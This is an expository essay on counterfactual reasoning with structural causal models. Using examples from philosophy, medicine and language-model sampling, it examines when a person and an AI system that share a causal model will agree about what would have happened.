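No ranking of worlds can make all of these results true. Take a closest world where at least one of them goes, and suppose that Ada goes there. It must also be one of the closest worlds where Ada goes, since any closer world where Ada goes would also be a closer world where at least one of them goes. So Ben goes there and Cleo doesn't. But by the same reasoning, it is one of the closest worlds where Ben goes, so Cleo does go, which is a contradiction. Supposing that Ben or Cleo goes there leads to a contradiction in the same way.

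These models therefore allow a combination of counterfactuals that Lewis's account rules out. They also satisfy reversibility, which excludes some combinations his account allows, so neither framework is more general than the other.

The proof of the contradiction uses "or", because it considers worlds where Ada or Ben or Cleo goes, although none of the three counterfactuals contains the word. Galles and Pearl had set aside one of Lewis's axioms because it concerned antecedents with "or", which their language could not express. Halpern showed that the proof needs an axiom of this kind. An axiom about sentences that a language cannot express can therefore still restrict which of the language's own sentences can be true together.

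The mismatch may matter little in practice. Halpern knows of no interesting real situation that requires a model like the one for the three friends, and he suspects that such models don't represent causation well. Some equations in physics are cyclic, such as those connecting pressure and volume, but an acyclic model that includes time may be able to capture any particular case.

In *A Rule-Based Modal View of Causal Reasoning*, Lorini also recovers Lewis's framework for models with feedback, provided their variables are all either true or false. Lorini lets worlds differ in their equations as well as in what happens. "Had Ada gone" then becomes "had it been a law that Ada goes", and the closest worlds are those that keep as many of the actual equations as possible. Lorini proves that an intervention gives the same answer as this Lewis-style conditional whenever the equations have a solution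 after the intervention. The contradiction about the party no longer arises, because in a world where Ada goes by law, Ben merely happens to go, so that world is not one of the closest worlds where Ben goes by law.

The drawback is that the antecedent is now about laws instead of events. This fits Markus's conclusion in *Causal effects and counterfactual conditionals* (2021) that one can write Pearl's theory in a rival's notation, but that deep differences rule out any stronger equivalence.

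### What a model leaves unranked

Even an acyclic model contains less information than a similarity ordering. Suppose two independent switches, A and B, are both off. Under the model, had either switch been on, the other would still have been off. So any ranking that fits the model must put "only A on" and "only B on" closer to the actual world than "both on". But the model doesn't determine whether "only A on" or "only B on" is closer.

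Three people could therefore share the model and the context but rank the worlds differently. One ranks "only A on" as closest, another ranks "only B on" as closest, and the third treats them as tied. They agree about every counterfactual that specifies which switches are on, but not about "had at least one switch been on, it would have been A", which is true on the first ranking and false on the other two. Halpern's translation allows all three rankings because it fixes little beyond the closest world for each setting of the variables.

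This makes agreement easier to reach than on Lewis's account, because people don't have to settle how every possible world compares with every other, as long as they stick to antecedents that specify the values of variables.

### When supposing a truth changes the model

A further difference appears when the consequent is itself a counterfactual. Briggs (2012), in *Interventionist counterfactuals*, extended the causal account to such sentences and found that modus ponens fails. This rule, which lets us infer C from "if A, then C" and A, seems to be among the safest in logic.

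The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Debates over Counterfactual Principles* presents Briggs's example. A captain orders a soldier to execute a prisoner. The soldier is accurate, and so loyal that he shoots only when ordered to. He shoots and the prisoner dies. Now consider this inference:

- If the soldier had shot, then even if the captain hadn't given the order, the prisoner would have died.
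- The soldier did shoot.
- So if the captain hadn't given the order, the prisoner would have died.

The premises seem true and the conclusion seems false, and the causal account gives the same results. In the model, one equation has the soldier shoot exactly when the captain gives the order, and another has the prisoner die exactly when the soldier shoots. To evaluate the first premise, one replaces the soldier's equation with "the soldier shoots". The prisoner then dies whether or not the order is cancelled. To evaluate the conclusion, one cancels the order in the original model, where the soldier still obeys the captain, so the prisoner lives.

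The intervention on the soldier changed no facts, because he had already shot. But it cut the connection between the captain and the soldier, which affects what would happen under a further supposition. On Lewis's account, supposing something that is already true can't have this effect, because no world is closer to the actual world than the actual world itself.

One response, from Stern, keeps the idea of closeness and builds on Vann McGee's work, in which we evaluate a sentence at a world under a set of hypotheses. Once we have supposed that the soldier shoots, we keep that hypothesis while supposing that the captain gives no order. The actual world can then remain closest to itself without changing the causal account's verdicts about the prisoner.

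Vandenburgh keeps modus ponens by redefining an intervention as a change to the values of exogenous variables, and to no more of them than the antecedent requires, rather than a replacement of equations. The soldier actually shot, so supposing that he did requires no change. The first premise then has the same truth value as the conclusion, and both are false. The account therefore rejects a premise that seems true, and it also allows backtracking. Fisher offers another reply to Briggs in *Causal counterfactuals are not interventionist counterfactuals*, but also argues that accounts based strictly on interventions face counterexamples of their own.

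A result by the philosopher Allan Gibbard suggests that the trouble can also arise without causal models. We naturally hear the first premise as "if the soldier had shot and the captain hadn't given the order, the prisoner would have died". Import-export is the principle that we can always merge two suppositions in this way. Gibbard proved that if a conditional obeys both import-export and modus ponens, along with some standard logic, then "if A, C" means only "either A is false or C is true". Every counterfactual with a false antecedent would then be true, which is absurd. So anyone who wants to merge suppositions freely has to give up modus ponens somewhere, with or without causal models.

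This problem has a limited effect on agreement between reasoners. Briggs notes that modus ponens still holds when the consequent contains no conditional. Two people who share a model but handle nested suppositions differently will disagree about the captain and the soldier, but they can still agree about tomatoes and forest fires.

### The argument

Suppose that a person and an AI system are considering a counterfactual about the variables in an acyclic model, and that its consequent contains no further counterfactual. The argument that they will agree has four premises:

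1. They accept the same equations and the same probability distribution over the exogenous variables.
2. They assume the same context, and they hold the same facts fixed in the imagined case.
3. The antecedent picks out exactly one intervention.
4. Both of them carry out that intervention, and neither backtracks.

Therefore, they agree on whether the counterfactual is true.

Both reasoners replace the same equations with the same fixed values (premises 3 and 4). The remaining equations are the same (premise 1), and so are the exogenous values (premise 2). Replacing an equation with a fixed value only removes arrows from the graph, so it can't create a feedback loop, and the equations still have exactly one solution. Both reasoners must get the same value for every variable, and therefore the same answer about the consequent.

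Two people who share a causal model need its probability distribution to evaluate a counterfactual only when they have to infer the context from evidence. If they update the same distribution correctly on the same evidence, they assign the same probability to each possible context, and so to the counterfactual.

The argument does not require both of them to accept Pearl's account. By Halpern's result, someone who evaluates counterfactuals by ranking worlds, as Lewis does, will give the same answers if their ranking fits the model.

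The conclusion follows from the premises, so any disagreement means that at least one premise is false. In the tomato example, suppose another gardener thinks each unit of leafiness adds two units to the harvest, so that Z = X + 2Y + U3. This equation also fits the season, with U3 = −3 instead of −1. But had Y been 3, Z would have been 1 + 6 − 3 = 4, not 3, so the gardeners disagree because premise 1 is false. Someone who accepts the original equations can also reach 4 by imagining a season without the pest, which makes premise 2 false. And if the question is only what would have happened "had the plants been leafier", premise 3 is false, because Y could have been 3 or 10.

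Even when all four premises are true, the agreement does not extend to every causal judgment. Huber discusses two cases from Halpern and the philosopher Christopher Hitchcock. In one, lightning strikes, an arsonist drops a match, and either is enough to burn the forest. In the other, a bodyguard puts an antidote in someone's drink, but the assassin never added any poison. The victim survives if there is no poison or if there is an antidote, so the equation has the same form as the one for the fire. The counterfactuals are also alike, since the forest would still have burned without the match and the victim would still have survived without the antidote. Yet people call the match a cause of the fire and do not call the antidote a cause of the survival. Halpern and Hitchcock explain the difference by what is normal, since assassins don't usually poison people's drinks. On their view, people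 who share a model must also share a sense of what is normal to agree about causes.

Sharing a structural causal model guarantees only premise 1. An AI system that had only arrived at the variables humans use would not satisfy even premise 1. Premise 2 depends partly on knowledge of the particular case, such as whether there was a pest. The argument also needs a way of reading the sentence that settles what to hold fixed, which intervention the antecedent describes, and whether to intervene at all. Someone could know everything about the garden and still have to decide whether to include the pest in the imagined season.

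## Exogenous variables: agreeing on every experiment and disagreeing about one patient

The argument's first premise is that the person and the AI system accept the same equations and the same probability distribution over the exogenous variables. They could agree on the result of every possible experiment and still differ on the equations or the distribution, in which case their models may give opposite answers about a single patient.

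### A drug trial with two explanations

Suppose researchers randomly assign patients to take a drug or nothing, and half of each group recovers. At least two models fit this result. In the no-effect model, half the patients recover with or without the drug, and the other half stay ill either way. In the help-and-harm model, half the patients recover only if they take the drug, and the other half recover only if they don't.

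To write these as equations, let X be 1 for a patient who takes the drug, let Y be 1 for a patient who recovers, and let U be an exogenous variable that is 0 or 1 with equal probability:

- No effect: Y = U
- Help and harm: Y = 1 if X = U, and Y = 0 otherwise

In both models, half the patients would recover whether everyone took the drug or nobody did, so no trial of the drug, however large, can distinguish the models.

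The two models disagree about whether a patient who took the drug and recovered (X = 1, Y = 1) would have recovered without it. Pearl's first step gives U = 1 in both models, and his second sets X to 0. In the no-effect model, Y still equals U, so she would certainly have recovered, but in the help-and-harm model, X no longer equals U, so she certainly would not have. The models also disagree about whether the drug harms anyone, which would matter to an AI system instructed to avoid harm.

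Only the help-and-harm model has an arrow from the drug to recovery, but two models with the same causal graph could still disagree about the patient. Pearl, in *Comment* (2000), notes that a patient can respond to a yes-or-no treatment in only four ways: recovering only with it, only without it, either way, or neither way. If the drug helps a share h of the patients, it must harm the same share, because the recovery rates with and without it are equal. Half of the patients recover with the drug, including everyone it helps, so a proportion 2h of those who recover would have stayed ill without it. The trial results are consistent with any h from 0 to one half, so this proportion could be anything from 0% to 100%.

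A trial with unequal recovery rates narrows the range. If 70% of patients recover with the drug and 50% without it, the drug helps at least 20% of patients and at most 50%. The chance that a treated patient who recovered would have stayed ill without the drug is therefore between 29% and 71%. If everyone recovers with the drug and nobody recovers without it, that chance must be 100%.

Emadi (2026), in *The Causal Description Gap*, calculates how much information experiments can leave out. Suppose there are ten drugs and ten illnesses, and each drug either has no effect on its own illness or helps half of patients and harms the other half. That makes 1,024 models, all of which predict the same result for every experiment, including those that combine drugs. Picking out the right model takes ten yes-or-no answers that no experiment can provide. If any combination of the drugs might affect each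 illness in this way, it takes 100 such answers, one for each pairing of a drug with an illness. Emadi built these examples to be hard, with a fair coin flip hiding every effect, so experiments on ordinary systems may leave much less undetermined.

### The causal hierarchy theorem

The half-and-half trial is an extreme case, but experiments usually leave some counterfactuals undetermined. Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020) proved a general version of this, the *causal hierarchy theorem*, in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*. They showed that information at one of Pearl's three levels almost never determines everything at a higher level.

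For a given model, a higher level *collapses* to a lower one if every model that agrees with the given model at the lower level also agrees with it at the higher one. As *Neural Causal Abstractions* (2024) states the theorem, the models for which this happens have measure zero among all structural causal models, just as the points on a line drawn across a square have measure zero among the points in the square. If you picked a model at random, the probability that its experimental results determine all its counterfactuals would be zero.

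The theorem doesn't establish how large the disagreement is. If 99% of patients recover with a drug and 1% recover without it, experiments don't determine the counterfactual probability exactly, but they show that a treated patient who recovered had at least a 98.9% chance of staying ill without the drug. The exceptional set has measure zero, but its members can be common in practice because people build machines, such as light switches, to work predictably every time.

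### Three answers for Alice

When outcomes vary by degree, even a randomized trial with a simple outcome distribution leaves room for disagreement about a single patient. De Lara (2025), in *Canonical Representations of Markovian Structural Causal Models*, imagines a trial that assigns each patient a random dose t between 0 and 10. The average health outcome at dose t is m(t) = 10 sin(πt/14), and individual outcomes follow a bell curve around this average with a standard deviation of 1. Alice received dose 4 and had an outcome of 5. What would her outcome have been at dose 6?

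The average is m(4) = 7.82 at dose 4 and m(6) = 9.75 at dose 6, so the higher dose improves health by 1.93 on average. Alice did much worse than average, by 7.82 − 5 = 2.82. The answer depends on what happens to this shortfall when the dose changes. De Lara compares three models, all with the same results in every experiment:

- **Rank-preserving:** the outcome is m(t) + U, where U is the patient's own noise value. Alice's U is −2.82 at any dose, so her outcome at dose 6 would have been 9.75 − 2.82 = 6.93.
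- **Rank-reversing:** the outcome is m(t) + U below dose 5 and m(t) − U above it. Patients who do worst at dose 4 do best at dose 6, and Alice's outcome would have been 9.75 + 2.82 = 12.57.
- **Gaussian process:** each patient has a whole random curve of outcomes, one for every dose, and outcomes at nearby doses tend to be similar. The correlation between doses 4 and 6 is exp(−(6 − 4)²/8) = 0.61. Alice's expected outcome is therefore 9.75 − 0.61 × 2.82, or about 8.0, with a standard deviation of √(1 − 0.61²), or about 0.8.

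The models also differ on how many patients would be worse off at the higher dose. Moving everyone from dose 4 to dose 6 would harm nobody in the rank-preserving model, about 1.5% of patients in the Gaussian-process model, and one patient in six in the rank-reversing model.

De Lara calls the choice between such models "arbitrary and unfalsifiable", and proposes a way of writing causal models that keeps this choice separate from the parts an experiment can test. "Arbitrary" seems too strong for the rank-reversing model. That model requires that whatever makes a patient respond badly just below dose 5 makes the same patient respond well just above it, and most pharmacologists would reject that without running a trial. But they would have no such reason to prefer 6.9 to 8.0. The correlation of 0.61 comes from a number De Lara picked for illustration, and other choices would put Alice's expected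 outcome anywhere from 6.9 to 9.7.

People often make this choice without noticing. De Lara points out that writing an outcome as an average plus noise commits the writer to rank preservation, even though it looks like a neutral way to describe data. Two analysts who use this common form will agree about Alice, but their agreement is not evidence that they are right.

### When two models must agree

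Two people can share a model even if they describe its exogenous variables differently. Suppose two doctors both accept the no-effect model, but one writes U = 1 for patients who will recover and the other writes U = 0. They will agree on every counterfactual, because each can translate the other's U by swapping 0 and 1.

Chen and Du's *Exogenous Isomorphism for Counterfactual Identifiability* makes this precise. Two models without feedback loops are *exogenously isomorphic* if they can list the variables in the same causal order and there is a one-to-one translation between their exogenous variables, one variable at a time, that meets two conditions:

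1. Translated values have the same probabilities.
2. Each equation gives the same result as its counterpart when one puts in the translated exogenous value, whatever values the other causes take.

Chen and Du prove that exogenously isomorphic models agree on all counterfactuals. Their proof follows Pearl's steps. The same evidence selects matching exogenous values in both models, and the matching equations then give the same results after any intervention.

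The no-effect and help-and-harm models fail the second condition because no single translation of U works for both treated and untreated patients. Treated patients recover when U = 1 in both models, so the translation would have to leave U unchanged. Untreated patients recover when U = 1 in the no-effect model but when U = 0 in the help-and-harm model, so the translation would have to swap the two values.

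Exogenous isomorphism is sufficient for agreement on counterfactuals but not necessary. If one doctor's exogenous variable also included each patient's shoe size, the two doctors' variables would no longer match one-to-one, but the counterfactuals would be unchanged. The argument's first premise is therefore stronger than necessary. An AI system could describe the background causes of recovery in terms no doctor would recognise and still agree with the doctor about every patient.

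According to Chen and Du, one way to guarantee an isomorphism is to require monotonicity, which means that in each equation, a higher exogenous value always raises the result, or always lowers it, whatever the other causes are. Two people's monotonic models are isomorphic if the people agree on the causal order and the observed distribution, that distribution gives positive density to every combination of values, and the exogenous variables in each model are independent.

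Alice's case shows why. If higher U always means a better outcome, patients rank the same by outcome as by U. The dose does not affect U, so each patient keeps the same rank at every dose. At dose 4, Alice did worse than about 99.8% of patients would, so she must have the same low rank at dose 6, which means an outcome of 6.9. The rank-reversing model violates monotonicity because higher U helps at low doses and hurts at high ones. The Gaussian-process model violates it because no single number determines how a patient responds to every dose.

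For yes-or-no outcomes, monotonicity usually means that the treatment harms nobody. In the half-and-half trial, a drug that harms nobody also helps nobody, so only the no-effect model is possible. Under the same assumption, the drug in the trial with recovery rates of 70% and 50% must help exactly 20% of patients, and a treated patient who recovered had a 29% chance of staying ill without it.

Monotonicity often fails in physical systems. Tan, Chen and Du (2026), in *Counterfactual Identifiability Beyond Global Monotonicity*, give the example of a robot touching an object, where the same small disturbance can push the object in opposite directions depending on the contact. They replace monotonicity with two weaker conditions. First, once the other causes are known, the outcome determines the exogenous value. Second, the translation between the model and any alternative model that fits the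 same data does not depend on the values of the other causes.

The first condition isn't enough on its own. Suppose U follows a bell curve centred on 0. The equation Y = U fits the same data as an equation that sets Y to U when X is positive and to −U when X is negative, because the curve is symmetrical. In both models, observing X = 1 and Y = y implies that U = y. But if X had been −1, Y would have been y in the first model and −y in the second.

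Tan and colleagues prove that, given the first condition, the second is equivalent to exogenous isomorphism. The second condition therefore describes exactly what agreement requires, but it gives little help in judging when to expect agreement. For almost any model with continuous noise, one could build a rival that fits the same data by reversing the ranks of the noise whenever X is negative, so excluding such rivals requires something besides the data.

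Their experiments suggest that building in the right structure helps when effects change direction. In simulations where the direction flipped at a threshold, the average squared error of their method's counterfactual predictions was 0.16, against 0.73 for a method that assumed monotonicity. But in a simulated pushing task with few such reversals, their method correctly predicted whether a changed action would succeed only 56% of the time, compared with 75% for a simple linear model. They could measure these errors because a simulator can rerun the same episode with a different action, which nobody can do with a patient.

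### Dawid's objection and Pearl's reply

The statistician Philip Dawid argued, roughly, that there may be nothing to disagree about if no trial can reveal what would have happened to the patient. In *Causal inference without counterfactuals*, Dawid (2000) wrote of such outcomes that "by definition one can never observe such quantities". He added that one cannot test the assumptions people make about them, even though the conclusions may depend on those assumptions. He also held that models should lead to the same conclusions if no observation can tell them apart, but the two models of the drug trial lead to different conclusions about the patient.

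Dawid thinks science can do without these counterfactuals. In *Decision-theoretic foundations for statistical causality*, Dawid (2021) treats causal inference as "assisted decision-making", in which someone uses data about other people to make their own decision. A patient deciding whether to take the drug needs to know the recovery rates with and without it, and both models give the same rates. When Pearl and others proposed using counterfactuals to choose treatments for individual patients, Dawid and Senn (2023) called the approach "dangerously misguided" in *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals*.

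Pearl's *Comment*, a reply to Dawid's 2000 article, compares counterfactuals to Ohm's law, which implies what the voltage across a resistor would have been had the current been different. The law is easy to test, even though nobody can measure both currents at the same moment. Pearl also argues that Dawid's warning defeats itself, because a false assumption does no harm if the conclusion resting on it has no practical consequences, and any consequences it does have provide a test.

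Pearl's main example is aspirin. In his view, someone who says that a headache went away because of the aspirin is predicting that aspirin will help the same person next time. Researchers could check this by following people through many headaches. The same method would distinguish the two models of the drug trial if the illness recurred and each patient's U stayed the same. Patients who had recovered with the drug would always recover without it in the no-effect model, and would never recover without it in the help-and-harm model.

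But this test works only if U is a lasting trait, such as a gene. If U takes a new value by chance with each illness, half of these patients will recover next time in both models, so the test can't answer the question about the first illness. Pearl acknowledges that the test assumes people's characteristics do not change, and says this assumption can be tested in principle. The test also can't be used for events that happen only once, such as death.

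Pearl's second way to test such assumptions is to compare trials with what happens when people choose for themselves. Suppose that outside the trial, patients like those in it decide whether to take the drug, and 90% of them recover. If the drug had no effect on anyone, only half would recover whatever they chose. So it must help some patients and harm others, and the patients or their doctors must have some idea which. At most 10% of patients would stay ill either way, so the drug helps at least 40%. A treated patient in the trial who recovered therefore had at least an 80% chance of staying ill without the drug. Dawid was wrong to say that nothing could test these assumptions. But the comparison could not have distinguished the two models if patients had chosen blindly, because half would then have recovered in both.

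### A middle position

Pearl assumes that with enough detail about a patient, the outcome would no longer be a matter of chance. Beckers (2025), in *Causal Counterfactuals Reconsidered*, agrees with Dawid that this assumption is unwarranted but still holds, like Pearl, that counterfactuals are meaningful. When a model contains probabilities, Pearl makes it deterministic by adding a variable for how each individual would respond, such as a patient's type in the drug trial. Beckers accepts these variables when they stand for something real, but argues that sometimes there is nothing real they could stand for.

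Suppose a die's result determines a prize, and there are no facts about the result beyond which number came up. A coarser model records only whether the die showed a six. If it didn't, the prize could be any of five amounts. One could make this model deterministic by adding a variable W for which of the other numbers came up. But Beckers requires every combination of values to make sense, including a six with W = 3, and that would have to be a special kind of six, which by assumption does not exist. Beckers rejects the reply that the modeller should have chosen better variables, on the grounds that nobody has a criterion for good variables that doesn't assume what is at issue.

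Beckers's rule applies to models that leave out no causes and contain only real properties. Under this rule, what actually happened gives no information about how things would have turned out given different causes. So a patient who recovered with the drug would have had a one-half chance of recovering without it, the same as anybody else. Under Pearl's approach, that chance could be anything from 0 to 1, depending on the unknown distribution of types. If dose were the only cause of Alice's outcome, her expected outcome at dose 6 under Beckers's rule would be the average, 9.7.

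The rule does not make every chance event start afresh. Morgenbesser's coin still lands heads, because your bet is not among its causes.

Beckers cites an example from Andrew Gelman and Jonas Mikhaeil that makes the rule attractive. Two guns hold one bullet each, but one gun has six chambers and the other has seven. Someone spins the six-chamber gun, fires it at himself and dies. On Beckers's rule, he would have had a 6/7 chance of surviving with the other gun. If we assume monotonicity instead, the seven-chamber gun never kills anyone who would have survived the six-chamber gun. The one in seven people it kills are then all among the one in six killed by the other gun, so he would have had a 6/7 chance of dying anyway. That assumption seems wrong for two separate spins, though a similar one seemed natural for doses of a drug.

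The rule is equivalent to one that Sainyam Galhotra and Joseph Halpern proposed independently, and Dawid himself briefly suggested the same independence assumption. But most models of patients leave out some causes. Age, genes and diet all affect recovery, and adding them would change the answer for a particular patient. Beckers accepts that the rule is most useful for systems that people have built, including computer programs.

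### What a language model would have answered

A language model is one such system. It writes one *token* at a time, usually a word or part of one, by computing a probability for every possible next token and drawing one at random according to those probabilities. Suppose a model answers one prompt with "blue" 60% of the time and "red" 40% of the time, and answers a slightly different prompt with "blue" 40% of the time and "red" 60% of the time. Someone enters the first prompt and gets "blue". What would the model have answered if they had entered the second prompt instead?

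It depends on how one represents the random draw:

- One can treat the draw as pure chance and run the model on the second prompt. The answer is "blue" with a probability of 40%.
- One can use the *Gumbel-max* method, which adds a random number to the logarithm of each token's probability and picks the token with the highest total. The random numbers come from a particular distribution, the Gumbel distribution, which makes each token win exactly as often as it should. One then keeps the random numbers that led to "blue" and changes the prompt. Any numbers that make "blue" win on the second prompt also make it win on the first, so the probability is 40/60, or 67%.
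- One can list the tokens from most to least likely and draw a single number between 0 and 1. On the first prompt, numbers below 0.6 give "blue". On the second they give "red", which is now first on the list. Keeping the same number therefore gives "red" for certain.

All three methods give the right probabilities for both prompts, so no amount of prompting would reveal which one was in use.

Chatzi et al. and Ravfogel et al. chose Gumbel-max because it keeps counterfactual answers close to the actual one. A different token can be chosen only if the new prompt multiplies its probability by a larger factor than the original token's. Beckers (2025), in *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models*, grants that this is useful for some purposes, such as comparing several language models with fewer samples. Staying close to the actual answer is a hindrance, however, when explaining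 that answer by finding a small change to the prompt that would have produced a very different one. Beckers holds that running the model again gives the ordinary meaning of the counterfactual, and that Gumbel-max is for a narrower question, about what the output might have been if it had also stayed close to the original.

An engineer could also answer the question more literally. Computers generate random numbers with a deterministic procedure, so an engineer who had recorded its starting point could rerun the program with the second prompt and see what came out. But replacing the random-number generator would change this answer without changing any probability, and most people would say that the language model was still the same. Two engineers who knew every line of the code could therefore disagree about what the model would have answered, because only one of them counted the generator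 as part of it.

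## Background conditions: which facts are held fixed

The argument's second premise is that the person and the AI system assume the same context and hold the same facts fixed in the imagined case. This premise can be false even if they accept the same equations. One of them may take for granted something the other treats as open to change, they may have different evidence about what happened, or they may deliberately hold different facts fixed. Only the disagreement about what happened is bound to shrink as they learn more about the case.

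### What a model takes for granted

A forest fire needs oxygen, but few people investigating one would mention it. Halpern (2018), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, describes two ways of leaving it in the background. A modeler can make oxygen an exogenous variable, so that its value is given, or leave it out and write an equation that works as long as there is enough. Either way, the modeler can't ask what would have happened without oxygen, because Halpern allows interventions only on endogenous variables. Someone studying fires on Mount Everest, where the air is thin, would make oxygen endogenous and could then ask that question.

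Halpern lets antecedents mention only endogenous variables. Huber considers this restriction artificial and allows exogenous variables too. This helps with counterfactuals about oxygen only if the model has a variable for oxygen.

A forest ranger's model that leaves out oxygen can be consistent with an AI system's model that includes it. Halpern (2014), in *Appropriate Causal Models and the Stability of Causation*, calls one model a *conservative extension* of another if it adds endogenous variables without changing how the old ones respond to interventions on each other. He proved that two such models agree on every counterfactual that mentions only the old variables. If the AI system's model is a conservative extension of the ranger's, they will therefore agree about whether the forest would have burned without the match. The AI system can also answer questions about oxygen that the ranger's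 model cannot express, but the ranger can add oxygen as a variable.

Halpern and Hitchcock (2011) argue in *Actual Causation and the Art of Modeling* that the world determines the equations once someone has chosen the variables, but that the choice of variables is partly subjective. In their example, an engineer blames a serious traffic accident on the road design, an educator on the driver's poor training, a sociologist on the pub near the highway, and a psychologist on the driver's recent breakup. All four could accept one model containing all these factors and agree on what would have happened without any one of them. They would still disagree about what caused the accident.

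Some choices of variables are bad. Halpern and Hitchcock imagine a careless camper who will go camping in early June unless there is a forest fire in May, and who will start a fire if he goes. If a single variable records whether the fire happens in May, in June or never, the equations imply that starting a fire in June would make him go camping at the beginning of the month. Using separate variables for May and June avoids this absurd result. People can therefore criticise each other's variables by pointing to the false counterfactuals that result from them.

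### Different evidence about the same case

Two doctors can share a causal model and still disagree about whether a patient would have survived without a drug. Suppose both know that the drug is dangerous for people with high blood pressure, but only one has measured the patient's blood pressure. The other has the same equations but is missing part of the context. A doctor who didn't know about the danger would have the wrong equations, and so wouldn't share the model.

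In an example from Halpern, the equations are not in doubt. Ten expert marksmen fire at a prisoner, who dies. One rifle held live ammunition and the others held blanks, but none of the marksmen knows which was which. Each marksman should therefore think there is a 10% chance that the prisoner would have lived if that marksman had not fired. Whoever loaded the rifles can say with certainty whether the prisoner would have lived. If an inspector shows everyone that a particular rifle held blanks, the man who fired it can lower his estimate to zero, and the other nine raise theirs to one in nine. Once the inspector finds the live rifle, everyone agrees on whether the prisoner would have lived if any given marksman had not fired.

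Evidence that reveals the context removes this kind of disagreement, because the context is a fact about the actual case. An AI system that has read more of the records than a person has could often end such a dispute by showing the relevant ones. Evidence can't settle disputes over exogenous values that leave no trace, such as how a patient who recovered with a drug would have responded without it.

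### Suzy, Billy and the bottle

Even people who know the whole context can disagree if one of them holds an additional fact fixed. In a standard example from philosophy, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it. Billy's aim was just as good, so his rock would have shattered the bottle if hers had not. Halpern and Pass (2025), in *Causality Without Causal Models*, use a model with five variables, each of which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. ST and BT stand for Suzy's and Billy's throws, SH and BH for their rocks hitting the intact bottle, and BS for the bottle shattering. The exogenous variables determine who throws, and the other equations are:

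- SH = ST
- BH = 1 if BT = 1 and SH = 0, and BH = 0 otherwise
- BS = max(SH, BH)

| Case | ST | BT | SH | BH | BS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What actually happened | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Suzy doesn't throw | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Suzy doesn't throw, and Billy's rock still doesn't hit | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If Suzy had not thrown, Billy's rock would have hit the bottle and shattered it. But if we also hold fixed the fact that Billy's rock never hit, the bottle would have survived. Both answers follow from the same equations and context, but the second requires an additional intervention, BH = 0.

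As an answer to the ordinary question of what would have happened had Suzy not thrown, the last row is odd. It describes a well-aimed rock with nothing in its way that somehow fails to hit. Its use is in explaining why we say that Suzy's throw broke the bottle and Billy's didn't. Courts often apply the *but-for test*, on which an act caused an injury only if the injury would not have happened without it. Suzy's throw fails this test. Halpern and Pass use a definition of *actual causation*, meaning what caused what in a particular case, that comes from Halpern's work with Pearl. Roughly, A caused B if both happened and there are some facts such that, had they stayed as they actually were and A not happened, B would not have happened either. (A must also contain nothing superfluous, or "Suzy threw and somebody sneezed" would count as a cause.)

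Suzy's throw counts as a cause because we hold fixed the fact that Billy's rock never hit. For Billy's throw to count as a cause in the same way, we would have to hold fixed that Suzy's rock never hit, but it did.

This definition requires only that a suitable set of facts exists, so people who apply it to the same model and context will agree about causes without choosing which facts to hold fixed. But they may use different definitions. According to *Counterfactual Spaces* (2026), researchers have spent decades proposing definitions of actual causation and finding counterexamples to them, and some now argue that there is no single right definition.

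### A loan decision with two paths

Holding an extra fact fixed is more natural when a cause works along several paths. In an example from Halpern and Pass, an applicant's gender affects a loan decision through salary and through how reliable the bank thinks the applicant is, because the bank sees men as less likely to repay. To get definite answers, suppose men earn more than women and the bank lends only to applicants with high salaries who seem reliable. The bank turns down a man with a high salary because it thinks he is unreliable. Would it have given him the loan had he been a woman?

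- If both paths operate, he would have seemed reliable but earned less, so the bank would still have refused.
- If his salary stays as it was, he would have seemed reliable and earned enough, so he would have got the loan.
- If his perceived reliability stays as it was, he would have earned less and still seemed unreliable, so the bank would have refused.

Halpern and Pass suggest that we might think it legitimate for the bank to consider salary but not perceived reliability. An auditor who takes this view would test for discrimination by holding salary fixed, and would find it. Another auditor, who thinks the difference in pay is itself unfair, might let both salary and perceived reliability vary with gender and conclude that a woman would have done no better. The auditors could know everything about the applicant and the bank and still give opposite answers, because they disagree about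 what is fair. They could stop contradicting each other by saying which facts they are holding fixed, but they could not work out from the causal model which question to ask.

### How a new variable can change what counts as a cause

The definition of actual causation that Halpern and Pearl published in 2005 is more permissive because it also lets us set other variables to values they did not actually have. For example, if lightning and a match were each enough to start a fire, the match counts as a cause because the fire would have depended on it if there had been no lightning. To limit this permissiveness, the definition requires that the cause still produce the effect when we return any of the other variables to their actual values. Billy's throw fails this requirement because, if we suppose that Suzy hadn't thrown and return BH to its actual value of 0, the bottle survives even though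 Billy throws.

The result depends on having a variable for whether Billy's rock hits. A simpler model has variables only for the two throws and the bottle, with the equation BS = max(ST, BT). This equation has the same form as the one for the fire, so Billy's throw counts as a cause along with Suzy's. Adding the two variables for hits means Billy's throw is no longer a cause. The larger model is a conservative extension of the simpler one, so every counterfactual about the throws and the bottle has the same truth value in both. Two people could therefore agree on all of those counterfactuals and still disagree about whether Billy's throw was a cause.

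The same thing can happen when two people describe one equation differently. Halpern discusses a lamp, from the philosopher Brad Weslake, with three switches that can each be at −1, 0 or 1. It is on whenever at least two switches match. Switch A is at 1 and the other two match at −1, so A's position seems irrelevant. But with three switches and three positions, at least two switches match exactly when some position is empty. If the lamp works by detecting empty positions, it is on because no switch is at 0, and A's being at 1 rather than 0 is part of the reason. The definition counts A's position as a cause when Halpern adds variables for empty positions, but not when he adds variables for matching switches.

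Verdicts about causes can keep changing as we add variables to a model. In the earlier case, a bodyguard puts an antidote in unpoisoned coffee. If the model contains only the antidote and the victim's survival, the antidote isn't a cause, because the victim survives regardless. If we add a variable for the assassin's poison, the antidote becomes a cause, because survival depends on it when we suppose that there was poison. If we add another variable for whether the antidote neutralises any poison, the antidote stops being a cause, because it neutralised nothing. We could then add a second potential assassin, and so on. Halpern proved that a verdict can alternate in this way forever, even though each model is a conservative extension of the last.

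He finds this "somewhat disconcerting" but doubts that it matters much in practice. A child may first think that throwing a rock is enough to break a bottle, and later realise that the rock has to hit it. After that, few new details should matter, because we would probably have noticed them already if they did. Halpern and Hitchcock suggest that a lawyer could defend a model by showing that adding variables doesn't change its verdict. They also suspect that new variables matter only when they change the pattern of paths in the causal graph. The variables for hits do this by creating a path from Suzy's throw, through her rock hitting the bottle, to Billy's rock not hitting it.

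### Ranking what is normal

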